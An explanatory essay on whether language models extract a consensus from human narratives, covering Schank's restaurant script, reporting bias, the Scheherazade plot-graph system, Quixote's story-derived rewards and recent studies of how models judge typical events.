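# Whether large language models extract a consensus from human narratives

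## Scripts, stories and the meaning of consensus extraction

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from an enormous quantity of human writing. If asked how a visit to a restaurant goes, it will give a sensible order of events: the customer comes in, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. No programmer wrote that sequence into the model. The model may have learned what most written accounts of restaurants have in common, or it may be repeating one good description it absorbed. It may also hold something like the full range of restaurant visits, including odd ones, and have produced a likely one this time.

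Consensus extraction means keeping what recurs across many independent accounts of a situation and dropping what is particular to one. Researchers used to collect dozens of stories about one situation and merge them with software into a plot graph, a map of which events come before others. Language models are instead trained on general text. It is hard to tell from a model's good answer whether this training also extracts a consensus, because other processes could have produced the same answer.

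### Scripts

The restaurant is the standard example because of the AI researcher Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson. Their 1975 paper *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* introduced the script to account for what people know about everyday situations, and described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand stories. In a companion paper, *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank defined a script as a causal chain of events that make up the normal course of a familiar situation, with each action setting up the conditions for the next.

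Schank's restaurant script takes the customer's point of view and has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. It has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and a reason, hunger. Only two events are crucial, eating the food and handing over the money, and everything else has alternatives. A customer can order from a waiter or pick up a dish in a cafeteria, and can pay the waitress, pay the cashier or put the meal on a bill. A script is therefore a set of paths that branch and come together again at the crucial points. His evidence that readers use scripts was partly grammatical. If John goes into a restaurant and complains to "the waitress", no reader asks which waitress, although the story has not mentioned one before.

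Schank thought that a script forms in memory when a sequence of events is repeated often enough, so someone who has never been to a football game has no script for one. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, added that the details of a single occasion fade, leaving the common pattern plus anything unusual. This is very close to consensus extraction, with a person's own experiences as the accounts. He had also begun to doubt that the patterns are as specific as "visit to the dentist", because people in experiments confused stories about dentists with stories about doctors, which suggests that memory merges different kinds of situation as well as repeated instances of the same kind.

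Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people share scripts. They asked Stanford undergraduates to list about 20 things that people generally do in a familiar situation. The 33 students assigned the restaurant mentioned actions 730 times in total, and only four actions were named by just one student. To turn the lists into a script, the researchers included actions named by at least a quarter of the students. They chose that threshold because it fell at a gap in the data, and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. It gives a restaurant script of 25 actions, including putting a napkin on one's lap and ordering dessert. The strictest of their three thresholds leaves six: being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. The consensus of even a small and very uniform group therefore depends on how much agreement the researcher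 requires.

### What storytellers leave unsaid

Bower and his colleagues had first asked students to write a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor. The students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, or about the frustration of waiting. The researchers got descriptions of the routine itself only when they asked for lists.

Schank observed that speakers normally assume the listener knows what follows from entering a restaurant and do not mention it. In a teaching example from *Scripts*, a University of Texas course page, John orders a big steak, finds that he has forgotten his wallet and has to wash dishes. The story never mentions him eating.

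Stating the obvious can also mislead. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, studied what readers infer from sentences that tell them what they would have assumed anyway. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) gives the example "Mary went to a restaurant. She ate there!" Some readers, though not all, conclude that Mary does not usually eat when she goes to restaurants. *Hey, guess what* (2026) attributes such inferences to listeners' assumption that the speaker is cooperative. If someone mentions that a man thanked his boss sincerely, listeners assume the sincerity is worth reporting, so presumably he is not usually sincere.

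Writers of restaurant stories thus have especially little reason to mention eating, although it is one of the two events that define Schank's script. Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, name this gap between what happens and what people write down, known as reporting bias, as an obstacle to learning scripts from text. They also tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on baking a cake, and one of its lists had the cake served at the table before it went into the oven. *ScEdit* (2025) separates narrative scripts, which relate events as a story does, from goal-oriented scripts, which set out the steps towards a goal. Scripts can also come from recipes and instructions, which are goal-oriented and whose writers do spell out the steps.

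### Training and sampling a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text from a very large corpus and predicts the next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The prediction assigns a probability to every possible piece. After "she asked the waiter for the", a large share might go to "bill" and "menu" and almost none to "accordion". The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable, and repeats this process an immense number of times. No step calls for a consensus. The model does best by matching the proportions in the text, and so, as de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) put it in *Waste Not, Want Not*, language models learn the full space of possible continuations.

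A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has had no further training. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about restaurants, it may well continue with another question, as in an exam paper. Base models are awkward to use, and few people outside research use them, but they offer the most direct view of what the model learned from its corpus.

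Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for good results. This can narrow the range of what a model produces without erasing what it learned. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant from 2024, to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls. It described the split correctly when asked, but the prompt contained the numbers. Their test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative. When GPT-4o answered in the role of 100 different people, its pooled replies were 0.46 from the real American answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When they asked it directly how the public had answered, the distance fell to 0.22. In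 three families of smaller open models, the post-trained version on average sampled less accurately than its base model, although the base models were not reliable either.

Temperature is a setting that people choose when they run a trained model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program picks one. At a temperature of 1, it picks in proportion to those probabilities, so a continuation with a 10% probability turns up about one time in ten. Lower temperatures favour the most probable continuations, and near zero the program picks the top one almost every time. Higher temperatures give unlikely continuations more of a chance. The same model can therefore look varied or monotonous depending on the temperature, even though the setting doesn't change what the model learned.

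### Consensus, mixture and copy

Suppose a corpus held 100 independent accounts of eating out. In 70 the customer pays after the meal, in 28 the customer pays at the counter beforehand, and in two the customer leaves without paying. A model might keep only the majority pattern (consensus), keep all three patterns in their original proportions (mixture), or reproduce one of the accounts (copy). These possibilities lead to different predictions.

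| | Events that most accounts share | Rare variants | Accounts that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Appear almost every time | Disappear | The majority version wins |
| Mixture | Appear about as often as in the sources | Appear at about their share in the sources | Each version turns up in some answers, in proportion |
| Copy | Appear if the copied account has them | Appear if the copied account has them, with its incidental details | The answer takes the side of the copied account |

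Common events are nearly useless for distinguishing a consensus from a mixture or a copy, since the customer orders before eating in all three, so a sensible list of restaurant events proves little. Customers who slip out are better evidence. Over 1,000 answers, a mixture should produce about 20 of them and a consensus none, while a copy should produce either none or 1,000, probably with the same details each time.

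A mixture can look like a consensus. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved for an idealised case, with unlimited data and equally likely sources, that a model trained to imitate many experts learns the average of their probabilities, which is a mixture. Sampling it at low temperature then amounts to a majority vote among the experts. In their chess experiment, a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at a level of around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, apparently because individual players' blunders were outvoted. Only the temperature differed between the model's weak and strong play. If an assistant never mentions a customer who slips out, the cause may therefore be what it learned, its post-training or the sampling. Drawing many samples from a base model at a temperature of 1 is a fairer test, as is asking directly how common each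 variant is.

"Consensus" can also refer to more than one calculation. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that the mean, the median, the most common outcome and the text produced by always choosing the most likely next word can be different points in the same distribution of possible texts. Merging accounts event by event can also produce a consensus that few people gave. If 60% of diners order wine and 60% drive home, a list of majority events includes both, though as few as 20% of diners may have done both.

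Whether accounts are independent matters as much as how many agree. If a thousand websites copy one author's description of a restaurant visit, a model trained on all of them learns from a thousand matching accounts with a single source. In extreme cases, the model can reproduce the passage nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The same caution applies to a model's own answers. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to build a standard version of an average person's day. The researchers asked the model to describe such a day in ten separate calls, grouped the sentences that described the same event, and put the events in their most common order. This procedure extracts a consensus, but all ten accounts came from one model, so their agreement is evidence about GPT-4o-mini and only indirectly about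 how people spend their days.

### Three meanings of "typical"

A typical restaurant visit can mean the kind that usually happens, the kind people usually tell, or the kind people approve of. *Modeling the predictive potential of extralinguistic context with script knowledge* notes that a very likely event can still be an unlikely thing to say, because saying it would inform nobody. People also regularly do many things they would not recommend. The students in the 1979 study seem to have distinguished between what people do and what they approve of, since their script for attending a lecture has checking the time among its most popular actions and daydreaming further down. The napkin on the lap is harder to classify because it could be an observation about diners or a rule of good manners.

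Text mixes these meanings, and a model may too. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 in separate prompts for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For hours of television a day, the answers averaged 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25 respectively. Across 36 such quantities, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average 24 times, somewhat more often than expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 was apparently giving a small stock number to almost everything, including 3.7 for calories in a day and 3.2 for hours of sleep in a night. Since the ideal number of lies or parking tickets is zero, a small number will often land on the ideal side by accident.

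Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids the problem. The prompt listed the glubbing hours of 100 people, centred on 45, with a grade for each. In some runs more glubbing was healthy and earned better grades, and in others less was healthy and did. GPT-4 reported the average accurately either way, but the number it gave spontaneously shifted towards the end with the better grades. The group's later summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), extends the finding to 500 real concepts and 15 models, and reports that the pull towards the ideal grows with model size and with post-training. The group could separate only coarsely how much of the pull comes from the pretraining text and how much from post-training.

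## How plot-graph systems built a typical story from many tellings

Scheherazade, a program from the Georgia Institute of Technology, extracts a consensus from stories in steps that anyone can inspect. Boyang Li, Mark Riedl and colleagues developed it from 2012 onwards, and presented it as a story generator in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013). They wanted a computer to tell stories about any everyday situation, but programmers had been writing the necessary knowledge by hand, as scripts. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues report in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd* that a simple model of restaurant behaviour took 87 rules, and a game about attending a prom took 5,000. Scheherazade instead merges a few dozen short stories about one situation into a plot graph.

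### Collecting the stories

The researchers recruited writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each writer received a situation and a cast, such as a bank robbery with John as the robber and Sally as the teller. The instructions asked for one activity and one verb per sentence, and for names instead of pronouns, because the language software of the time handled more complicated text poorly. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) reprints one of the stories. John enters the bank, shows Sally his gun, demands the money and leaves with it. Sally calls the police, who catch him, and a court convicts him. In another story, John thanks Sally before he walks out with the money.

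The collections were small, with 30 stories about a fast-food restaurant, 38 about taking a date to the cinema and 60 about the robbery. The fast-food stories averaged fewer than eight sentences. Li and his colleagues first thought about 40 stories were enough for one situation, but later settled on 60 to 80. Each story cost 60 cents to a dollar, so the stories for one graph cost less than $100 in total.

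### Grouping sentences into events

"John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger" describe the same event in different words. To match such sentences, the program compares their verbs and main nouns using WordNet, a database of English word meanings. It also compares how far through the story each sentence comes, because some events differ only in timing. At the cinema, for example, people wait in line for tickets and later wait in line for popcorn. A clustering algorithm then groups similar sentences into events, never putting two sentences from the same story in the same group.

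The researchers checked these groups against groups they made by hand. For the fast-food stories, precision (roughly, the share of the program's matches that were right) was 0.81, and recall (the share of the true matches that it found) was 0.74. The cinema stories were more varied, and the figures fell to 0.76 and 0.61. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) reports a purity of 80.4% for the robbery stories, meaning that about four in five sentences belonged to the main event of their group.

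Mistakes at this stage harm every later step, so the researchers corrected the groups by hand before building the graphs discussed here. They expected that paid workers could make these corrections in future. The graphs therefore show what the method achieves with nearly perfect groups, which the software did not produce on its own.

Grouping also removes most of what is particular to one story. In the robbery graph, a group needed at least four sentences to count as an event. More than a fifth of the sentences in the robbery stories described something no group covered. In at least one of the cinema stories, Sally slaps John, but too few writers mentioned the slap for it to appear in the graph.

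### Deciding which event comes first

For any two events A and B, the program counts the stories that contain both (n) and how many of those stories place A before B (k). The support for "A before B" is k/n.

Suppose 40 people write about a restaurant visit. Ordering and paying both appear in 36 stories, and ordering comes first in 27 of those. The support for "ordering before paying" is 27/36, or 0.75. The four stories that leave out one of the events don't affect the result.

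A link enters the graph if its support exceeds a threshold that the researchers set for the whole graph. They used 0.6 for the robbery. At that threshold, the graph includes the restaurant link, so a generated story will normally have the customer order before paying, even though nine of the 36 writers put paying first. At 0.8, a graph built from the same 40 stories leaves out the link, and a generated story can have the two events in either order.

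Support is the same for 3 stories out of 4 as for 27 out of 36, so the 2012 system added a measure of confidence. The calculation adds s hypothetical unseen stories. If all of them favoured the link, the support would be (k + s)/(n + s), and if none did, it would be k/(n + s). Confidence is 1 minus the difference between these figures, or n/(n + s). If s is 2, for example, confidence is 0.95 for the 36 stories and 0.67 for the 4.

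A later version of Scheherazade replaced both measures with one, the probability that a fair coin tossed n times would land heads fewer than k times. This comes to 0.998 for 27 out of 36 and 0.69 for 3 out of 4, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps the link based on 36 stories and rejects the one based on four. However, the score reflects how sure one can be that a majority exists more than how large that majority is. If 1,000 people wrote stories and split 520 to 480, the score would be about 0.89, and a nearly even split would become a rule. This hardly matters with 60 stories per situation, but it would with many more.

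One threshold for a whole graph also throws out some good links, so the program has a repair step. For each pair of events it compares the distance in the graph (the number of steps on the shortest path between them) with the average distance in the stories. The overall error is the mean of the squared differences:

error = average of (graph distance − story distance)²

If the stories usually put four steps between entering and eating, but the graph allows a customer to eat immediately on entering, then a link is probably missing. The program looks for a link that would restore the gap among those whose evidence fell below the cut-off, and adds it if doing so reduces the error and creates no loop. Over 128 combinations of settings, this cut the error by an average of 42% for the fast-food graph and 47% for the cinema graph.

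### Alternatives and optional events

Some robbers in the stories hand Sally a note, and others pull out a gun and demand the money aloud. A list of common events would include the note and the gun, and a robber who followed it would use both. To prevent this, Scheherazade looks for pairs of events in which the presence of one predicts the absence of the other. It uses a standard quantity, mutual information:

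MI(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum has one term for each of four cases: a story contains both events, only A, only B, or neither. In each term, p(a, b) is the share of stories that fit the case, p(a) is the share that match it on event A, and p(b) is the share that match it on event B. The sum is zero if the events are independent. Events that always occur together also score highly, so the program also requires the terms for "only A" and "only B" to add up to more than zero. In the robbery graph, a pair had to meet this requirement and have mutual information above 0.05.

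In the earlier example of diners who order wine and drive home, if only 20% do both, the mutual information is about 0.29 (using natural logarithms) and the pair easily passes both tests. The graph therefore prevents stories in which a customer drives home drunk, but it also rules out something a fifth of the diners did. The robbery graph has a similar fault. If John demands the money, Sally can no longer give him the bag, even though both could happen in a robbery.

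Optional events come from a conflict between the two kinds of link. The program generally treats "A before B" as meaning that B cannot happen until A has. If A and B also exclude each other, B can never happen, so the program marks the events as optional unless the graph has another route to B. Sally's greeting is optional in the robbery graph, so John can pull out his gun before she says hello. Once the gun is out, she can no longer greet him. The "optional" label keeps the graph consistent, but it's a poor guide to how common an event is, because an event that few writers mentioned can still be compulsory.

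The finished robbery graph has 31 events and allows at least 149,148 sequences. Since the graph came from 60 stories, almost all of these sequences are robberies that no writer described.

### Did the graphs match what people expect?

The researchers had people edit 100 robbery stories generated from a graph, along with the 60 original stories, to make them more coherent. The editors removed an average of 0.76 events from each generated story and 0.30 from each human one. Two events, waiting in line and opening the bank door, accounted for almost two thirds of the removals from the generated stories. Only six of the 60 writers had mentioned waiting in line and only nine had mentioned the door, but the graph had made both part of the standard version. The difference between generated and human stories disappeared when those two events were excluded.

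The order of events was worse. Editors moved about five events in each generated story and about half an event in each human one. About a third of the moves in the generated stories were a matter of taste, since they produced an order that the graph also allowed. When the researchers ignored the graph and drew events at random, editors moved nearly 15. The 2013 paper concludes that the generated stories are comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people, which seems fair for the choice of events but generous for their order. The generated stories were also nearly twice as long, at 23 events against 13, because the graph combines steps from many writers, including steps that others had left out.

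In a separate test, 144 people judged which of two events on a cinema date comes first, or said they could not tell. Their answers matched the graph 53% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Everyone agreed on only 29% of the pairs, and on those the match rose to 76%. A later way of choosing the links raised the match to 57% overall and 88% on the unanimous pairs.

### What the researchers fixed by hand

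Scheherazade could extract a consensus from so few stories because people had made several decisions before the program started counting. They had given the accounts roughly equal weight. Each story came from a paid writer, so no widely copied version of the robbery could dominate the collection. Two sentences from the same story could not go in the same group, so a writer who kept returning to the gun was counted only once.

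The researchers had also asked for typical ways a robbery might go, so a writer who remembered an extraordinary one had a reason to leave it out. This request only partly worked, as with the students whom Bower and his colleagues asked for boring stories. Writers tended to mention either finding a table or sitting down, but not both, because one obviously follows the other. The researchers then used that pair in the instructions as an example of what not to omit, but this helped only a little.

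The program never had to identify what a story was about, either, because every text in the robbery collection described a bank robbery from start to finish, with the same two characters. In ordinary writing, a robbery may take up one sentence of a news report or several chapters of a novel, and the writer may start with the trial.

Finally, the cut-offs were explicit, at four sentences for an event, 0.6 for an order and 0.05 for an exclusion. A critic who thinks waiting in line doesn't belong in a robbery can raise the four-sentence minimum and see which other events disappear. If pretraining on general text also produces a consensus, it does so without equal votes, a request for the typical case, labelled situations or a stated threshold.

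### From a graph to rewards

Quixote, which Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison introduced in 2016, uses the consensus to train a program to act. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which sequence of actions earns the most reward. Deciding what to reward is easy for a game with a score but hard for acceptable behaviour in a shop, so Quixote derives the rewards from stories.

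Harrison and Riedl's method starts from the event sequences that Scheherazade's analysis allows, which they call plots. It matches each event to any action in the simulated world whose label is similar enough to the event's wording, based on a chosen threshold. It drops events with no matching action. The resulting plots form a tree, in which plots with the same opening share a trunk and branch off where they differ.

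An action that moves the story to the next event in the tree earns 2 points multiplied by the similarity score, so one with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1.6 points. The agent loses 1 point for every other action. The agent's position in the tree is part of the information it learns from. Without it, John could repeatedly collect the reward for entering the bank by walking in and out.

Harrison and Riedl tested this in Robbery World, a small simulation with John, Sally, the police and 97 possible actions. One agent learns what all the characters should do. A run ends when John leaves with the money, the police arrest him or somebody kills him. The 60 robbery stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of them slight reorderings of one another. The researchers trained the agent with two ordinary rewards and then with rewards from the stories. They called the learned behaviour consistent if the agent's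 best sequence of actions corresponded to one of the plots used in training.

| Source of the reward | Plots used | What the agent learned | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching any ending | None | The police arrive immediately and arrest John before he takes anything | No |
| John leaving with the money | None | John enters, opens the register, takes the money and leaves without dealing with anyone | No |
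| Stories, with actions matched by hand | Up to about 350,000 | A robbery that follows one of the plots | Yes |
| Stories, similarity threshold 0.8 | 3 | A robbery without police | Yes |
| Stories, similarity threshold 0.7 | 52 | Much the same robbery as with matching by hand | Yes |
| Stories, similarity threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | A robbery in which showing the gun counts as many different events | Yes |

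With ordinary rewards, the agent behaved efficiently, but not in a way any storyteller would recognise as a robbery. With the stories, it left the shortest route and interacted with other characters, as Quixote was meant to make it do. Failing to match a story event to an action didn't always matter. At a threshold of 0.7, the program found no action for the arrival of the police, but the agent still learned to bring them in because later events depended on it.

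The measure of success is weak, though, because the agent was rewarded for following a plot and then tested on whether it had followed one. At a threshold of 0.6 the behaviour passed, although Harrison and Riedl thought most people would find it unnatural. They did not ask anyone to judge the robberies, and they tried only one simulated world. The police also disappeared at 0.8 because the software couldn't match their part of the story to the available actions, not because of anything the storytellers wrote, so the agent received only the parts of the consensus that the software could translate.

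### Whether a consensus carries values

Riedl and Harrison's larger aim was value alignment, which means ensuring that an AI system pursues only goals that benefit people. No programmer can write down everything that people care about. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), they hypothesized that an AI able to read and understand stories could learn a culture's tacit values.

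Riedl argued in Georgia Tech's news release of the same title (2016) that fables, novels and other literature teach children how to behave through examples of proper and improper conduct, and could do the same for machines. The release describes a robot told to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy, but a robot trained with Quixote would earn its rewards by waiting in line and paying.

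This example is appealing because nobody has to think of the rule against robbing pharmacies. People who write about collecting a prescription routinely have the customer queue and pay, so the prohibition is implicit in their stories. A programmer who tried to list forbidden acts would be sure to miss some.

The bank-robbery graph is a problem for this argument, because the same procedure, given stories about robberies, rewarded John for showing a gun. Sixty writers had agreed on how a robbery goes, which doesn't imply that any of them thought anyone should rob a bank. A plot graph records events, their order, which ones exclude each other and which are optional, but not what the writers thought of them. In the story that Harrison and Riedl reprint, the conviction comes closest to a judgment of John's conduct, and it is not among the 31 events in the 2012 graph. That graph includes the arrest,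 but it also includes John driving away. In the pharmacy example, the researchers supplied the approval by choosing a situation in which the usual way to behave is also acceptable.

Stories are also full of villains. Georgia Tech says Quixote learns to act like the protagonist rather than the antagonist. But the protagonist of a robbery story is arguably the robber, and the published method has no step that identifies a hero. It rewards any character's action that advances the plot. Riedl told the Atlanta radio station WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that the system is named after a character who read medieval literature and decided to become a knight. That decision goes badly in Cervantes' novel, so the example perhaps supports the objection to learning from stories more than it supports the system.

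One reader in a LessWrong discussion suggested starting an AI on simple tales with distinct good and evil, then adding morally complicated stories once it had a secure base. That might help, but somebody would have to sort the tales, and the AI's values would come from that sorting. Riedl, quoted in the same discussion, makes the fairly modest claim that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after the stories it received, and has not learned "do not steal."

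The robbery graph does not refute his hypothesis, which was about an AI that understands stories. Scheherazade keeps the events and discards the rest of the text, including the tone, the narrator's comments and any sympathy for Sally. Much of what people in a culture think about robbery is in the discarded text, which language models also train on.

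## What human narratives leave out and exaggerate

Researchers paid Scheherazade's writers to describe a typical bank robbery. Most of the text that language models train on comes from people who wrote for their own readers and purposes, and nobody asked them to describe what is typical. People rarely write about an uneventful lunch, but someone who saw another customer climb out of a window to avoid the bill probably would.

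Suppose that one restaurant visit in 1,000 ends with the customer leaving without paying, and that people write about half of those visits but only one in 100 of the ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 visits, 100 end without payment and produce 50 accounts, while the other 99,900 produce 999. About 4.8% of the accounts then describe something that happens in 0.1% of visits. More generally, if an event has probability p, people report it at rate r when it happens, and they report occasions without it at rate s, then

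share of accounts = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·s)

For an event that happens only some of the time, this equals p only if r and s are the same.

These accounts are distorted before a model trains on them. A model that learned their mixture perfectly would have nearly one customer in 20 slip out. A consensus would leave out those customers, but it couldn't restore what the writers skipped. If only a fifth of restaurant stories mention eating, the one-quarter threshold that Bower and his colleagues applied to their students' lists would remove eating from the script.

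### How far mentions depart from real frequencies

Programs that collect general knowledge from text usually assume that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears often. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned this assumption using word counts from about a trillion words of web text, dating from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Even with "inhaled" and "exhaled" included, the total for breathing was only 1.9 million. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

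For crashes, they could set the counts beside official US figures. The last column below divides the mentions by the crashes.

| | Crashes in 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years, other countries and fiction, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, a reader who judged by mentions alone would think that plane crashes are more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes.

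Some of the results depend on the counting method. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may breathe". It found breathing 41,215 times and murder only 16,890 times, partly because it discards murders with no stated victim. The result for lateness holds with both methods. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time" in the web text, and Knext found 31,168 cases of people being late and 14 of people being on time.

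Gordon and Van Durme offer two explanations for the bias. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's view that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The second is that people write about what interests them, whether or not it is rare. A report on a forest fire will mention the homes it destroyed, even though readers would expect that, but probably not the chipmunks it killed. People don't report an unusual scratch on someone's left arm because it doesn't matter. The bias also differs between an encyclopedia, a novel and a sports page, so no single adjustment, such as giving less weight to rare events, would correct the counts. Some basic facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, hardly appear in text.

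Repetition was a limited guide to the quality of Knext's claims. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of them, people found claims more acceptable if Knext had extracted them at least twice rather than once, but further repetitions made almost no difference. This complicates consensus extraction, because once a second source has provided useful evidence that a claim isn't a mistake, further repetition may only show that people like the subject.

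### Did early language models correct the bias?

A language model does more than count words, and it might infer from many contexts that people breathe. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on GPT-2 and on BERT and RoBERTa, two models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. Their results are dated, since the largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a small fraction of the number in later models.

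Shwartz and Choi used US statistics to estimate how often a person does or undergoes about 20 things in a lifetime, from 660 million breaths to a small chance of being murdered. They then measured the probability that language models gave each one as a completion of sentences such as "The person is ...". Breathing makes up 24% of the real total but 0.4% of the mentions in web text, and BERT gave it 2%, which is closer to the real share. Being murdered makes up a negligible share of the real total but 3% of the mentions, and BERT exaggerated it further, to 5%.

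Overall, the models were further from reality than the word counts were. On a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, where zero means they are identical, the word counts from web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports a similar result for object colours, with small models amplifying the bias in text by 5% to 6% on average.

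The test was a little unfair to the models, however, because pretraining rewards them for predicting what people write, and writers hardly ever follow "The person is" with "breathing". Shwartz and Choi measured what the models would write about people, which may differ from what the models could report if asked how often people breathe.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used a fairer comparison. They gave models pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, so a rare word couldn't make one sentence less probable than the other. In 128 pairs, swapping the participants generally made the event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, it made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".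 A model was right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. All five models had only been pretrained. For comparison, the researchers had people rate how plausible each sentence was and averaged the ratings.

| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
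| GPT-2 XL | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Humans scored perfectly partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not clearly separate the possible events from the impossible ones. The human score of 0.95 on likely and unlikely events is more informative, and every model scored well below it.

Some of the harder pairs were also ambiguous. People rated "The dentist assisted the orderly" as more plausible than the reverse, contradicting the researchers' label. But the models also scored below people on two other sets with clearer answers. On 395 pairs such as an actor winning an award or a battle, the models averaged 0.89 and people scored 0.99. On 38 pairs such as a cop arresting a criminal or the reverse, the models averaged 0.85 and people scored 1.00.

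Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Writers almost never describe laptops buying teachers, which makes such impossible events easy to identify, but they describe unlikely events often enough to make them harder to tell from likely ones. This is plausible, although the experiment did not measure how often either kind of event appeared in the training text. Another explanation is that impossible events are easier to detect from grammar and word use. "Bought" nearly always has a person or an organisation as its subject, and a model can learn this without knowing much about how buying works.

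For scripts, the likely and unlikely pairs matter more. Almost any system can avoid an impossible event, such as soup ordering a customer. Knowing whether customers usually pay before or after eating requires a sense of which possible events are normal.

### What people and current models call typical

*Hey, guess what*, by Alison Chi and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, directly examines this sense of the normal. They built EventTyp, a collection of 2,354 everyday situations, each with two follow-ups, one meant to be typical and the other less typical. For example, someone who thanks their boss might mean it, which is typical, or be in tears, which is less so. GPT-4o wrote most of the follow-ups, and people checked and corrected many of them.

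In the first experiment, 330 Americans rated how likely such events are in general, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Three people answered each question, and the researchers compared the majority answer with those of ten models from five families (GPT-5.4, Llama 3.1, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). They tested base models using the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and tested post-trained models with and without reasoning before the answer. This made 28 configurations.

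Agreement was mostly poor. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 on both kinds of event, with 0.43 for typical follow-ups and 0.51 for atypical ones. It was also the only configuration that, for both kinds, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time when names and a line of dialogue were added to the question.

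These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. If people and a model each call 90% of events likely, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. Even a perfect model of American opinion would score below 1, because there were only three raters and another three Americans might have voted differently. At least two of the three raters agreed with the researchers that the typical event was likely and the atypical one unlikely in only 36% of the newly written situations, compared with 71% of 24 situations from an earlier psychology experiment. The results are decent evidence that models and people often disagree about ordinary events, but we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from reporting bias.

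The second experiment tested what people infer when a speaker bothers to mention an ordinary event. It used 450 situations whose labels the first group had agreed with, and 575 participants who had passed a test of understanding implied meanings. In one situation, some participants read only that Anahita had thanked her boss, some also read "She meant it", and others read "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" All then rated how likely she is to mean it in general.

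The plain version made people rate ordinary events as more likely. Only the emphatic version consistently made them suspect that the event was unusual for that person, especially if this implied something unflattering about her. Kravtchenko and Demberg had found this effect without emphasis, perhaps because their longer stories stated what was normal. When the speaker mentioned an unusual event, such as Anahita being in tears, people thought it more likely than before, with or without the emphasis.

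All ten post-trained models also raised their ratings of unusual events after an emphatic mention, but far fewer lowered their ratings of ordinary ones. Six of the 28 configurations did both. Four of those six were large models that reasoned before answering, and none were base models. GPT-5.4 did both only with reasoning. Most of the models therefore treated a mention as a sign that something is common, even when the speaker's emphasis suggested the opposite. However, this tested how the models interpret a prompt, and they may not have learned from their training text in the same way.

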